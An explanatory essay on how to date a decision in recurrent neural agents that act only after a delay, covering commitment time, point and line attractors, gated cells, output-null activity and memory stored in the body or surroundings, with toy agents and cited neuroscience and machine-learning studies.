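# Dating a decision in a recurrent neural agent that acts only after a delay

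## Why does the start of a movement not date the decision?

A recurrent neural network is a network of simple units whose activity at each moment depends on both its current input and its own activity a moment earlier. A recurrent agent is such a network together with something it controls, such as a robot, a simulated arm or a program that picks left or right. The network's feedback gives the agent a memory, so it can choose an option, keep the choice in its internal activity and act on it much later.

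When an agent acts only after a delay, its decision is hard to date. An observer who sees the movement begin may not be able to tell whether the agent decided just before it or long before. Neuroscientists encountered this problem in animals that had learned to hold back a response, and several of the methods for dating a decision come from their work. Researchers now study the same problem in artificial agents, where they can record every unit, and in language models, which can settle on an answer before they write it.

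### The network and its memory

In the simplest form, two equations describe the agent's controller:

h(t+1) = f(W h(t) + U u(t) + b)

y(t) = V h(t)

Time runs in steps, numbered t. The hidden state h(t) lists the activity of each of the N internal units, and the input u(t) lists the sensor readings at that step, such as the loudness of a sound on the left and on the right. W is an N-by-N grid of recurrent weights, in which the number in row i and column j sets how strongly unit j drives unit i one step later. The grid U holds the corresponding weights from the inputs to the units, and b holds one constant per unit, its bias, which raises or lowers the unit's activity regardless of the inputs and the other units. The function f is then applied to each unit's sum separately. It is often the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The readout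 V is the grid of weights that turns the hidden state into the motor output y(t), which might be a speed or a pair of joint forces.

The details vary between published models. *Training Excitatory-Inhibitory Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks* (Song, Yang and Wang, 2016) starts from continuous time, where each unit drifts towards a value set by its inputs, at a pace set by a time constant τ. When time is divided into steps of length Δt, the unit keeps a fraction 1 − Δt/τ of its old value at each step and takes the rest from its new input. If Δt equals τ, the unit keeps none of its old value, and the update has the form given above.

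In a conventional recurrent network, the weights are fixed after training. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) explains that the state, h(t), is then the only part of the network that varies with time, so only the state can carry short-term memory. A choice that lasts through a delay must therefore be stored in h(t), unless the body or the surroundings keep a record of it.

A simplified case shows how early evidence survives. Suppose f returns its argument unchanged, b is zero and h(1) = 0. Then h(2) = U u(1), h(3) = U u(2) + W U u(1), h(4) = U u(3) + W U u(2) + W² U u(1), and so on. Each additional step multiplies an input's contribution by W again, a pattern that *How Temporal Correlations Shape Memory in Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) writes out in general form. With a single unit and W = 0.9, the evidence from step 1 has shrunk to 0.9⁸, or 43 percent, of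 its original size by the time the unit takes in the evidence from step 9. With W = 1, the unit keeps a running total of the evidence.

The readout works at every step, including those when the agent is supposed not to move. A network that waits therefore needs output-null activity, which is hidden activity that V cancels.

### Four moments in a trial

In one trial of a choice between left and right, the agent receives evidence that is usually noisy and spread over many steps. At some point the choice becomes predictable from the hidden state, at some point it becomes fixed, which is called commitment, and at some point the movement begins. These moments can be far apart, and they need not come in that order.

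Predictability depends on an observer, who records h(t) over many trials, notes the agent's final choice in each, and trains a probe, a simple model that predicts the choice from the hidden state. Wispinski, Stone and colleagues (2026) did this in *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning*, using an agent that judges the direction of moving dots and picks "left", "wait" or "right" at every step. Their probe, a logistic regression, reduces the recurrent activity at each step to one number, the decision variable. Its sign indicates the favoured option, and its size indicates the strength of the preference.

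A predictable choice may still change. If an agent has a habit of going right, we can predict its choice better than chance before any evidence arrives. *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions* (Luo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) separates the planning of an action from commitment because an animal can start preparing a movement before the stimulus and still take full account of what it then hears.

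The commitment time of a trial is the earliest moment after which no further evidence would change the choice, including evidence that might have arrived but did not. If the agent has no internal noise, its hidden state at step 2 and the inputs still to come determine what it will do at step 12, so replaying the rest of the run unchanged from step 2 always produces the same movement. This doesn't show that the agent had committed by step 2, because the same would be true of any deterministic machine. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about a language model that always writes its most likely next token. If restarted from the middle of its own answer, the model can only reproduce the rest.

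A commitment time depends on which alternatives are considered, so those alternatives have to be specified. For example, an agent may keep its choice when contrary evidence is weak but change it when that evidence is strong. *Dynamics-Induced Commitment in Learning-Based Robotic Penalty Kicks* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) specifies the alternatives for a robot that shoots at a goal. For each side of the goal, it estimates the highest probability with which any controller in a stated set could still send the ball there from the robot's present physical state. A side counts as available while that probability is at least a threshold, mainly one half. Commitment is the first lasting loss of a side. Momentum and the limits of the motors make the side unavailable, and the robot's higher-level controller may keep issuing new commands after its body can no longer carry them out.

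### Moving when ready and moving on a signal

In *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* (2006), Bogacz, Brown and colleagues distinguish a free-response paradigm, in which participants answer in their own time, from an interrogation paradigm, in which they answer when a signal tells them to. Many experiments on delayed action add a gap between the evidence and the signal. The network then has to store its choice until the signal comes. *Perceptual decision making* (2018) notes this of attractor networks, whose activity moves towards one of a few stable states.

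Free response looks like the easy case. Researchers who use it commonly take the start of the response as their working definition of commitment, as Luo and colleagues note. Even there the movement comes late, because part of every response time is non-decision time, which *Knowing When to Move* (2026) defines as the time that goes to processes outside the weighing of evidence, such as sensory encoding and the execution of the movement. Write t_c for the commitment time and m for the motor part of the delay. The movement then begins at

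t_move = t_c + m

and anyone who knows m can subtract it. Now impose a wait. An agent that has committed before the signal at t_go starts to move at

t_move = t_go + m

and t_c has dropped out. Early and late deciders set off together, so timing the movement more precisely does not help. (A real agent might set off a little faster when its choice is long settled, in which case m would carry a faint trace of t_c. The idealised version has no trace.)

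Movement can also start before the decision. *The cone method* deals with "go-before-you-know" tasks, in which people may have to start reaching before they have committed to a target, and some reaches bend towards the final choice in mid-air. In those cases t_move comes before t_c, and subtracting a motor delay would put the estimate even further before t_c.

One way round the problem is to give the agent a separate way to signal that it has finished deciding. *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations* describes a task in which a monkey watches moving dots and ends the viewing by looking at a blue target that stands for neither answer. This eye movement gives the time of the decision. After a variable delay, the monkey looks at one of two red targets to report which direction it chose.

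### Two agents that move alike

Two agents can start moving at the same step even if one stopped using the evidence earlier. Suppose agents A and B each receive nine pieces of evidence, one per step from step 1 to step 9. Each piece is worth +1, which favours right, or −1, which favours left. Both agents add up the evidence and move at step 12, to the right if the total is positive and to the left if it is negative. B's final total cannot be zero because nine is odd. Unlike B, A locks its choice once its total reaches 3 or −3 and ignores any later evidence. If A reaches neither bound, it uses its final total, as B does.

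| Step | Evidence | Total in A | Total in B | Chance that B's final total is positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 1 | 1 | 64% |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | +1 | 1 | 1 | 66% |
| 4 | +1 | 2 | 2 | 81% |
| 5 | +1 | 3 (locks) | 3 | 94% |
| 6 | +1 | 3 | 4 | 100% |
| 7 | −1 | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| 8 | +1 | 3 | 4 | 100% |
| 9 | −1 | 3 | 3 | 100% |

The percentages treat every piece of evidence still to come as the toss of a fair coin. (In the notation of the update equation, the total after step 5 sits in h(6), because an input shows up in the hidden state one step later.)

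Both agents make the same movement to the right at step 12, but A locked its choice at step 5 and B never locked. B's choice becomes safe after step 6, when the total is 4, because the three remaining pieces of evidence could not reverse it if each were worth −1. Nothing inside B changes at that step to lock the choice. A single piece worth −10 at step 7 would still reverse B's choice but not A's. B's commitment time is therefore step 6 if each piece can only be +1 or −1, but if larger pieces are possible, B stays open until the evidence ends. A's commitment time is step 5 in both cases.

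Both rules are established statistical tests. Suppose each piece of evidence points to the correct side with probability 0.6 and the two sides start out equally likely. A +1 multiplies the odds of right over left by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and a −1 divides them by 1.5, so the odds are 1.5 raised to the power of the running total. A locks when they reach 1.5³, about 3.4 to 1. A's rule is a sequential test, which needs the fewest pieces of evidence on average for a given error rate, as Bogacz and colleagues explain. B's rule is the fixed-sample test, which makes the fewest errors when the amount of evidence is set in advance.

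By that reasoning, A is a poor design for a task with an imposed wait, because it ignores evidence the agent could use without responding any later. It is still a serious hypothesis. *Neural integrators for decision making* describes both accounts of such tasks. Subjects may compare the totals when time runs out, or they may reach a bound early, ignore the remaining evidence and wait. Under the second account, the same mechanism could also serve tasks in which subjects choose when to respond. *Transient Oscillations of Neural Firing Rate Associated With Routing of Evidence* models monkeys in this way, with a bound that sets the response time when the animal chooses when to respond and only stops further accumulation when the experimenter controls the duration.

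### What each test counts as the decision

It is easy to say when A made its decision, but dating B's decision requires an operational definition that specifies which measurement or manipulation will determine the time. Researchers use several such definitions, and they do not all give the same time.

Experiments with free responses date the decision from the start of movement, often after subtracting an estimate of non-decision time. Models of evidence accumulation date it to when the decision variable reaches a boundary. This is A's locking rule, and B has no counterpart to it. Human participants can also report when they decided. In *Piercing of Consciousness as a Threshold-Crossing Operation*, participants reported the direction of moving dots after a delay, then set a clock hand to where it had been when they felt they had decided. In *Tracing the neural trajectories of evidence accumulation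 and motor preparation processes*, participants pressed a key when they decided. These methods date the felt decision, which may not coincide with when evidence stopped influencing the choice.

A switch test, in which the experimenter reverses the evidence partway through the trial and checks whether the final choice changes, comes closest to the definition of commitment. In *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003), Beer used one on a simulated agent that catches falling circles and dodges falling diamonds. Beer swapped the object at a given moment and checked whether the agent still responded to the old one. *Multiple decisions about one object involve parallel sensory acquisition* points out that in people too, disturbances of the stimulus can locate the end of deliberation, which has no outward sign when the experimenter sets the viewing time. A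 psychophysical kernel, the curve of how strongly evidence at each moment sways the choice, relies on random fluctuations in the evidence instead of a deliberate reversal. It dates the decision to the point where the curve falls to zero.

Tests on network activity use other criteria to date the decision. A probe dates it to the first step from which the probe can read the choice with a chosen accuracy, so the date depends on that accuracy. In the trial above, an ideal observer of B would date the decision to step 4 if the required accuracy were 80 percent and to step 5 if it were 90 percent. Luo and colleagues look for a change in the dynamics, from activity that the inputs drive to activity that mostly drives itself, and propose that this change marks commitment.

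Zhang and colleagues date a language model's commitment by its stabilised preference, the first point at which the answer it will eventually give leads by a set margin and then stays ahead until it appears. In the toy agents, we can treat the total as the preference and 3 as the margin. Both totals reach 3 at step 5 and stay positive until the movement, so both agents count as committed at step 5, even though one was still adding up evidence at step 9.

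## How can a recurrent network hold a choice without acting on it?

Agents A and B receive their last piece of evidence at step 9 and move at step 12. In between, their recurrent weights have to preserve the evidence total, or at least its sign, while the output stays at zero. Some networks do this with a hidden state that stays constant during the wait and others with one that keeps changing, which affects what an observer can learn from the activity.

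### Separate point attractors

The smallest network with two point attractors, stable states towards which its activity moves, is a single unit that excites itself:

h(t+1) = tanh(2 h(t))

If the evidence leaves the unit at 0.1, its activity rises through 0.20, 0.38, 0.64 and 0.85 and settles at about 0.96, where tanh(2 × 0.96) gives 0.96 again. Starting from 0.5, it settles at the same value a few steps sooner. Negative starting values lead to −0.96. Near either resting value, a small disturbance shrinks to about a sixth of its size at each step, so small amounts of noise don't erase the memory.

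A network of this kind retains which option won but not by how much. After a handful of steps, the unit's activity no longer shows whether it started at 0.1 or 0.5. *Flexible control of representational dynamics in a disinhibition-based model of decision-making* draws the same contrast between two kinds of persistent activity. Once the input ends, point attractors preserve only the category of the choice, while a line attractor preserves the ratio between the two inputs.

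Point attractors predict a steady pattern of activity for each choice during the wait. One mouse study, *Contextual gating of whisker-evoked responses by frontal cortex supports flexible decision making*, found something similar. A tone signaled whether the mouse should respond to a later whisker touch. After a "go" tone, activity in two frontal areas settled within about 200 milliseconds into what looked like a fixed point. However, the analysis used two summary dimensions that captured only about a quarter of the variance, so other parts of the activity may have kept changing.

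A stronger test is to withhold the go cue and see where the activity ends up. Pereira-Obilinovic, Daie and colleagues (2025), in *Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification*, fitted a recurrent network to recordings from 7,884 neurons in a frontal motor area of mice. The mice heard a brief tone indicating whether to lick left or right after a delay of 1.2 seconds. When the researchers removed the go cue from the fitted network, its activity settled into one of two stable states, one per choice. In some of the real trials, the go cue came at 1.8 seconds instead, and the choice-related activity had levelled off by 1.2 seconds.

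Before settling, though, the fitted network's activity moved through about ten dimensions. Early in the delay, pushing the activity along the axis that best separated left from right had little effect, because it returned to its old course. Pushing it along some directions that carried hardly any information about the choice reversed the outcome. The best direction for reading a choice may therefore be a poor one for changing it.

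### Line attractors

B needs a memory that keeps its total, such as the linear unit with W = 1. Every value of that unit is a resting state, and together these states form a line attractor. Totals of 3 and 5 stay distinct throughout the wait, and later evidence can still change either.

However, nothing pulls a disturbed state back, so noise accumulates. The weight also has to be very close to 1. Over 100 steps, a weight of 0.99 leaves 37 percent of the stored value, and a weight of 1.01 multiplies it by 2.7.

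Training can produce approximate line attractors. Researchers had described certain trained networks as ring attractors, which are line attractors bent into a circle. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) found that such a circle consists of a few fixed points, some stable and some unstable, joined by paths along which the activity moves slowly. It also argues that any robust circular attractor must have this structure unless the activity keeps going round it. Over a short delay the state hardly moves, and the network keeps a graded memory. Over a long enough delay the state settles at a stable point, and the network loses that graded memory. The same network can therefore look like a line attractor or a set of point attractors, depending on how long the experimenter waits.

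### Memory that keeps moving

A network can also hold a choice in activity that keeps changing. Suppose three units are in a row, where unit 3 drives unit 2, unit 2 drives unit 1, and the output depends only on unit 1. A choice for right enters as +1 in unit 3. The hidden state (h1, h2, h3) is then (0, 0, 1), followed by (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0), so the output is 0, 0 and then +1. A choice for left enters and comes out as −1. Each unit holds the choice for only one step, and the network needs no go signal because the length of the row sets the delay.

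Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, studied a linear network that receives a number and has to reproduce it after a delay τ, with no constraint on its output at other times. If the aim is to keep the weights small, the best recurrent weights for all but very short delays support a single persistent mode, close to a line attractor. This mode points along the readout, so the output shows the stored number throughout the delay. If the aim is to keep activity low, the best networks resemble the row of units. They pass the number through many directions that the readout ignores and amplify it as the response approaches.

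Qian and Pehlevan proved that the total squared activity of a network with N neurons is at least τ/N, where τ is the delay in multiples of the neurons' time constant. For 100 neurons and a delay of 10, this minimum is 0.1, whereas the persistent mode requires at least 10 during the delay alone. But they also proved that total squared activity multiplied by sensitivity to noise is at least τ², which is 100 here. A network with a total squared activity of 0.1 would therefore have a noise sensitivity of at least 1,000, compared with at least 10 for a network with a total squared activity of 10.

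Small weights led to separate fixed points in nonlinear networks trained to remember one of two stimuli. A strong enough penalty on activity removed the fixed points, and the networks carried the memory along a transient path instead. So the form of even a one-bit memory depends on what else the training rewards.

Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, trained more than 35,000 networks to delay their response to a cue. They found two main mechanisms, and in both the hidden state keeps moving during the delay. In the first, the state moves slowly through a region of slow points, and the response begins when it leaves that region. In the second, the state travels around a closed loop, called a limit cycle, and the network responds during one part of the loop. Their toy model of a limit cycle has activity sin(2πrt), where r is the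 number of turns per unit of time, and switches the output on when the sine becomes negative. That happens after half a turn, so a delay of 100 steps requires r = 1/200.

Both mechanisms can produce the same behaviour within the trial and differ only afterwards, when the limit cycle would produce a second response. Longer delays favoured limit cycles, as did higher learning rates (larger weight changes at each training step). When the task required the networks to fall silent again after responding, almost all of them used limit cycles. A small change to the task that is unrelated to the choice can therefore change how the network stores that choice.

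The choice is also harder to read when the memory moves. Suppose the state for right goes round a circle, (cos θ, sin θ), and the state for left is always at the opposite point, (−cos θ, −sin θ). An observer who looks only at the first unit sees its sign reverse every half turn, although the stored choice has not changed.

Slowly rising activity before a movement can also mislead, because it may look like growing support for an option when it only measures how long the animal has waited. *Integrator dynamics in the cortico-basal ganglia loop for flexible motor timing* describes mice that had to wait before licking, with a delay that varied between blocks of trials. Activity in the frontal cortex and the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, ramped up and worked as an adjustable timer. The researchers could decode the planned lick time from this activity in individual trials.

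### Gated cells

Ordinary recurrent units forget at a pace that their weights and time constants set. Gated cells can change that pace from one step to the next. The best-known type is the long short-term memory cell, or LSTM, which keeps a stored value c apart from the activity s that it passes on:

c(t) = F(t) c(t−1) + I(t) g(t)

s(t) = O(t) tanh(c(t))

Here g(t) is a candidate value that the cell calculates from the current input and the activity s of all the cells one step earlier. The forget gate F, input gate I and output gate O are numbers between 0 and 1 that the cell recalculates at every step from the same information.

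To carry a choice through a delay, the cell sets F near 1 and I near 0, so the stored value stays almost constant whatever evidence arrives. If O is also near 0, the cell outputs almost nothing until O rises. With F fixed at 0.99, the value would fade as it does in the linear unit with that weight, but the cell can raise F during the delay and lower it after the trial. Kurtkaya and colleagues suggest that gated networks handle long delays better because they can adjust their timescales in this way.

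The two agents from the toy example could use the same cell. Agent A would close the input gate when it locked its choice, and agent B would leave it open until the evidence ended. An observer has to record the gates and the stored value as well as s to see this difference, because s stays close to zero for either choice while the output gate is closed. Anyone who recorded only s would conclude that the network had no preference. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a related design, has no output gate, so its readout has to prevent the stored choice from causing an action during the delay.

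### Activity that the readout cancels

Most recurrent networks have no gate on their output, but they can still hold a choice without acting on it if they store it in output-null activity, a pattern n that the readout V maps to zero. Because V n = 0, V(h + n) = V h for any hidden state h, so the network can add or remove n without changing its output.

Networks usually have plenty of room for such patterns. In *Constraints on neural redundancy*, ten-dimensional neural activity controls a cursor's velocity in two dimensions, which leaves eight dimensions in which activity can change without affecting the cursor. A network with 100 units and one output has 99 such dimensions.

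The smallest case needs two units and the output y = h1 + h2. The state (1, −1) can stand for right and (−1, 1) for left, and both give an output of zero. Now suppose a go signal flips the sign of unit 2:

| Stored choice | State during the wait | Output | State after the flip | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | (1, −1) | 0 | (1, 1) | +2 |
| Left | (−1, 1) | 0 | (−1, −1) | −2 |

The output reveals nothing during the wait, however precisely we measure it. Anyone who can see unit 1 knows the choice all along.

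Recurrent weights can hold these two states in place. For example, each unit can excite itself with weight 1, inhibit the other with weight −1, and pass the sum through tanh. Unit 1 then receives h1 − h2, and unit 2 receives h2 − h1. The network settles at one of two point attractors, about (0.96, −0.96) or (−0.96, 0.96). If noise raises both units by the same amount, the output briefly departs from zero, but the difference between the units doesn't change, so the error vanishes at the next step.

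The go signal is harder to implement because it must change unit 2 from −1 to 1 or from 1 to −1, depending on the stored choice. An ordinary input can't do both, because it adds the same number whatever the unit is storing. Two extra units could make the signal depend on the choice, one active only when the network is storing right and the signal is on, and another that does the same for left. If the signal flips unit 2 itself, units 1 and 2 have the same value, so their difference is zero and the recurrent weights erase the choice at the next step. The output is then a single pulse. For a longer movement, the signal could flip only the copy of unit 2 that reaches the output, which leaves the memory intact.

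*Dynamic control of sequential retrieval speed in networks with heterogeneous learning rules* models a go signal as the removal of inhibition. One group of units holds a steady pattern while negative input keeps a second group from starting a sequence. When that input stops, the network runs through the sequence, which represents the movement.

Researchers dispute whether brains keep preparation silent by cancellation. The older explanation was that activity during a delay is a weaker version of the activity that causes movement and stays below a threshold. Kaufman and colleagues proposed the output-null account after recording from two motor areas of monkeys that saw a target and had to wait before reaching for it. Lebedev (2017), in *Cortical activity in the null space*, objected that their model appears to contradict some earlier results. Another possibility is that inhibitory neurons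 act as a gate. *The roles of monkey M1 neuron classes in movement preparation and execution* reports recordings that found no such neurons, but notes that they may be rare or hard to record from. In mice, *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making* identified the dimensions associated with movement by comparing activity across the brain with activity in the nuclei that drive licking. In an artificial agent, researchers can calculate the output-null patterns exactly because they know V.

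Some activity patterns produce no output now but cause movement later, and others never affect the output. In the row of three units, +1 in unit 3 produces no output at that step but produces +1 two steps later. *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation* bases its account of preparation on this difference. While preparing, the network has to control only the activity that will affect the coming movement, and the rest can vary freely. This may explain why monkeys' neural activity before a reach differs between short and long delays even though the movements are accurate after both.

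### Networks trained to respond after a delay

Jarne, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Parametrized Dynamics*, trained networks of 100 tanh units on several delayed decision tasks. In the simplest task, the network received one positive or negative pulse and had to produce an output of the same sign after a fixed delay. No go cue marked the end of the delay, so the network had to keep track of time as well as the choice. In another version, it had to respond after 50 steps to a weak pulse and after 100 to a strong one. In other tasks, it had to add up a noisy signal and report the sign of the total. For each task, the researchers trained ten networks from each of two kinds of random starting weights.

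Networks trained on the same task learned different solutions. Some oscillated during the delay and, in tasks with several delays, represented elapsed time by the number of cycles. Others had activity that slowly rose or decayed. Both kinds performed about equally well and settled at fixed points after the response. Initializing the recurrent weights as an orthogonal matrix, which preserves the length of the activity vector, made oscillation more likely. The paper is inconsistent about how the task affects the solution. In its results, networks that had to accumulate evidence consistently oscillated, but its discussion links oscillation to timing and slower, non-oscillating activity to accumulating evidence.

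To measure how far the activity lined up with the output weights, Jarne and colleagues used a generalised correlation. In the notation used here, with H standing for all the hidden states in a period set side by side, it is

ρ = ‖V H‖ / (‖V‖ ‖H‖)

where the double bars denote overall size, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The measure was close to 0 before the response and rose to between 0.25 and 0.30 when the response was due. The activity lined up with the input weights during the stimulus and had lost that alignment by the time of the response.

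Part of this result follows from how the networks were trained. For every step before the response, the researchers added a penalty proportional to the squared output, y(t)². The output is V h(t), which the numerator of ρ also measures, so a network that avoids the penalty must keep ρ near zero until the response is due. It must then move ρ away from zero because the task requires an output. The timing of the change therefore reflects the penalty and the task. It can't show that networks would keep their choices output-null without a penalty on early output, and in Qian and Pehlevan's unconstrained task the networks with the smallest weights did not.

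The penalty left other things open, including the choice between oscillating and ramping and the size of ρ during the response. With a single output, ρ² is the share of the squared activity that lies along the readout, so values of ρ from 0.25 to 0.30 mean that only 6 to 9 percent of the squared activity was driving the output even during the response.

Like movement onset, the rise in alignment marks when the response is released, not when the decision is made. In the simplest task, the pulse determines the correct answer at the start of the delay, but the alignment appears only at the end.

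### When preparation is worth the effort

A network that can hold a choice silently may still do better to prepare the movement only at the last moment. Schimel, Kao and Hennequin (2024), in *When and why does motor preparation arise in recurrent neural network models*, asked when early preparation helps. They modelled the motor cortex as a network of 200 units that drives a simulated arm with two joints. The arm had to reach one of eight targets within 600 milliseconds of a go cue. They used an optimisation algorithm to find the best outside input u(t) to the units at every moment before and after the cue, without training the network's weights for the task.

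The best input was the one with the lowest total cost. The cost had three parts: distance from the target, which counted more heavily as time went on, any movement before the cue, and the size of the input. Since the algorithm could place input anywhere in the trial, the design did not force the network to prepare. The researchers measured how much it did so with a preparation index:

preparation index = (total of ‖u(t)‖² before the go cue) / (total of ‖u(t)‖² after it)

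An index of zero means that all the input arrives after the cue. The index rose steeply with longer delays and levelled off at about 1.3 beyond 300 milliseconds. Preparation made the reaches faster and reduced the total input they required. It also made staying still slightly harder, but the benefits outweighed this.

Two-unit networks show why preparing can help. In one, a source unit drives a sink unit and receives nothing back. If the readout uses only the sink, the controller can load the source before the cue without causing movement, and the activity then flows into the sink and launches the arm. The index was 0.54 in this case. If the readout uses only the source, the controller can load only the sink without causing movement. Preparing is then useless because the sink has no influence on the source, and the index was about 0. In another network, where the two units drive each other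 in a rotation, the index was 0.58 whichever unit the readout used.

For larger networks, the researchers summarized this with two quantities. The first, α, measures how much future output comes from activity that is output-null now. The second, β, measures how readily the network's activity moves along the readout. Preparation should be useful when α is large, because activity that is silent now will contribute to later output, and when β is small, because the output is hard to steer directly. A linear formula based on α and β explained 93 percent of the variation in the index among networks of the same type. Without refitting, it explained 69 percent among networks with other kinds of connections. In *When preparation pays off*, a commentary on the work, Churchland (2024) suggests that the result likely explains why preparation occurs in nature.

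The conclusion depends on the chosen costs, and the main model was also given the cue time in advance. Preparation still arose in pilot runs with random delays. In those runs, activity reached a plateau early in the delay when the control was computed as if the cue might come at the next step, but not when it was computed for the most probable cue time.

In this model, the start of preparation reveals very little about the decision. An observer who dated the decision to the first preparatory activity would be measuring how long the network can retain input. The algorithm had the target from the beginning, and the network did not have to remember it. Even with a delay of 800 milliseconds, most of the input arrived only in the last few hundred, because the network would have lost anything earlier. Networks with slower units began preparing sooner. When the task called for two reaches in a row,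 preparatory activity peaked once before each reach, even though the algorithm had both targets from the start.

### Recurrence or outside input

In Schimel and colleagues' model, something outside the network stores the target and supplies the input. Real motor areas may work similarly, in which case the choice visible in their activity is stored somewhere else.

Recordings alone may not be enough to tell whether recurrent connections or outside input sustains activity during a delay. Bachschmid-Romano, Hatsopoulos and Brunel (2023), in *Interplay between external inputs and recurrent dynamics during movement preparation and execution*, fitted a network model to motor cortex activity from monkeys that saw a target, waited 1 to 1.5 seconds and then reached for it. In the model, either recurrent connections or direction-specific outside input could sustain the activity. Versions ranging from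 no recurrence to strong recurrence reproduced the main population measures about equally well.

To choose between the solutions, the researchers penalized outside input, reasoning that long-range signals probably use more energy. In the solution that needed the least input, a direction-specific signal from outside sustained the activity during preparation, and recurrent connections sustained most of it during movement. This result depends on the assumption about energy. The task also matters, because the target stayed on the screen throughout the delay and the monkeys did not have to remember it. In versions that relied on recurrence alone, small irregularities made the stored direction drift, as in an imperfect line attractor.

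In *Continuous input drives motor cortical dynamics during reaching*, Schwartz, Mao and Hasse (2026) combined artificial connections with recorded firing rates and concluded that signals from outside motor cortex caused its changes of state throughout the reaching task. This conflicts with the earlier model, in which recurrence dominates during movement.

Interventions give better evidence than model fits. The review *Embodied sensorimotor control* notes that rising activity during a delay could reflect movement along a continuous attractor, movement towards a point attractor, or a point attractor that an outside signal shifts. When researchers briefly disturbed the frontal motor area of mice with light, the activity either returned quickly to its previous course or switched to the other choice. The review takes this as support for a point attractor shifted by an outside signal. Pereira-Obilinovic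 and colleagues added the thalamus, a relay structure deep in the brain, to their fitted network. Cutting the connections between thalamus and cortex in either direction markedly reduced the activity during the delay, which agrees with experiments in mice. In this model, the loop between thalamus and cortex holds the memory, so a recording from the cortex shows only part of it.

A researcher can run the test directly on an artificial agent. After the evidence ends, the network receives identical inputs in trials that led to different choices, and the researcher checks whether its hidden states stay distinct and still produce the right movements. If they do, the recurrent connections are enough to hold the choice. If the states converge, the network was relying on its inputs, perhaps from another network or from the agent's body and surroundings, and the choice may have been present there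 well before it appeared in the hidden state.

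## Is the choice stored in the network, or in the body and surroundings?

A correct response after a delay doesn't prove that the agent's network remembered anything. Researchers have often tested robots for short-term memory with the road sign problem, in which a robot drives up a corridor, passes a light on one side, and several seconds later has to turn towards that side at a T-junction. But *Cognitive Offloading Does Not Prevent but Rather Promotes Cognitive Development* (Carvalho and Nolfi, 2016) describes a solution that needs no such memory. The robot steers towards the light while it can see it, then follows the nearby wall round the correct corner. The robot's distance from the walls stores the choice, and its sensors supply that distance at every step. This kind of controller is called reactive because its output depends only on its present input.

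An agent can also leave the record in its surroundings. *Learning Policies with External Memory* describes an agent that shuttles between a loading point and an unloading point. The agent sets a one-bit marker outside itself when it unloads, and moves right while it sees the marker and has not reached the loading point.

### Keeping time by moving the eyes

An agent can also use its position as a clock. In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019) trained agents to reproduce a time interval. Each agent viewed a simulated screen and could act only by shifting its gaze in small steps. It started a trial by looking at a central cross, and a target appeared elsewhere on the screen. A red cue flashed, followed after an interval by a yellow one. The agent then had to let the same interval pass again before looking at the target. Intervals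 ranged from 10 to 100 frames, or 167 to 1,667 milliseconds. The agent earned a reward if the interval it produced was close enough to the original, and the tolerance tightened as it collected rewards.

The main comparison was between two 128-unit controllers, an LSTM and a feedforward network, which carries no activity from one step to the next.

The LSTM agent reproduced the intervals almost perfectly, including some it had not trained on. Deverett and colleagues summarised its stored cell values by their first principal component, the single pattern across units that accounts for most of the variation. This number rose steadily between the two cues, then fell after the yellow one, returning to its starting value once the interval had passed again.

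The feedforward agent also learned the task, though more slowly and less precisely. Its intervals varied more, shifted towards the average at both extremes, and matched untrained durations less well. After the red cue, its gaze followed much the same path in every trial until the yellow cue flashed, then left that path from wherever it was and took another to the target. A longer first interval carried the gaze further along the first path, so the view from each point could indicate how much time had passed. The researchers called this autostigmergy, after stigmergy, in which animals coordinate through traces they leave in their environment.

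This explanation is hard to avoid for the feedforward agent, because its network could not store elapsed time. The evidence that the LSTM agent relied on its counters is weaker. It kept its gaze near the centre during the first interval, so it is very unlikely to have used gaze position to time that interval. But during the second interval, its gaze drifted steadily towards the target while the counters ran down. Either could have set the moment of response, and recordings alone can't show which one did.

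Other recurrent controllers also learned the task, including a GRU and an LSTM whose recurrent weights stayed at their random initial values. A recurrent network may therefore have a usable memory before its recurrent weights are trained.

### Robots that store a choice in their position

Before Deverett and colleagues studied when an agent acts, Carvalho and Nolfi had found a similar strategy for choosing which way to go. Their simulated robots drove through a maze with two junctions and four possible destinations. Two green signals in the first corridor, each on the left or right, indicated which way to turn at each junction. An evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to controllers and keeps the better ones, produced three kinds of robot. Reactive robots had sensors wired straight to motors. "Slow-unit" robots (this report's label) also had six internal units, each of which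 retained some of its own past activity. Fully recurrent robots had connections among those six units as well.

The best reactive robot reached the correct destination in 71.7 percent of trials, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Each signal shifted the robot sideways in the corridor, and its position and heading at the end of the corridor determined which way it turned and how widely. The width of that turn placed it on one side of the next corridor, which determined the second turn. A small network could predict the destination with 84 percent accuracy from the robot's position and heading 40 centimetres before the first junction. The best slow-unit and fully recurrent robots succeeded in 92.8 and 96.3 percent of trials, and they also steered into different positions for different destinations.

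Carvalho and Nolfi attribute this to early preparation. Robots that began to turn a little sooner did better, so evolution favored earlier turns until their start coincided with the signals. The turn then begins in the first corridor, and an observer who times it from the junction dates its start too late.

Recordings are harder to interpret when an agent can move during the delay. In *Temporal encoding in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Lin, Huang and Richards (2023) gave LSTM agents a left or right signal, a delay of 40 steps, and then a choice in which the opposite side was correct. When the agents could not move around, a decoder could read the signal from their activity throughout the delay. When they could walk around an arena during the delay, their units carried significant information about location but, after controlling for location, none about the signal or the elapsed time.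 The agents may have stored the choice in their location by walking to different places after different signals. But they also received an image of the arena with their position marked, so their activity would reflect location whether or not they used it as a memory.

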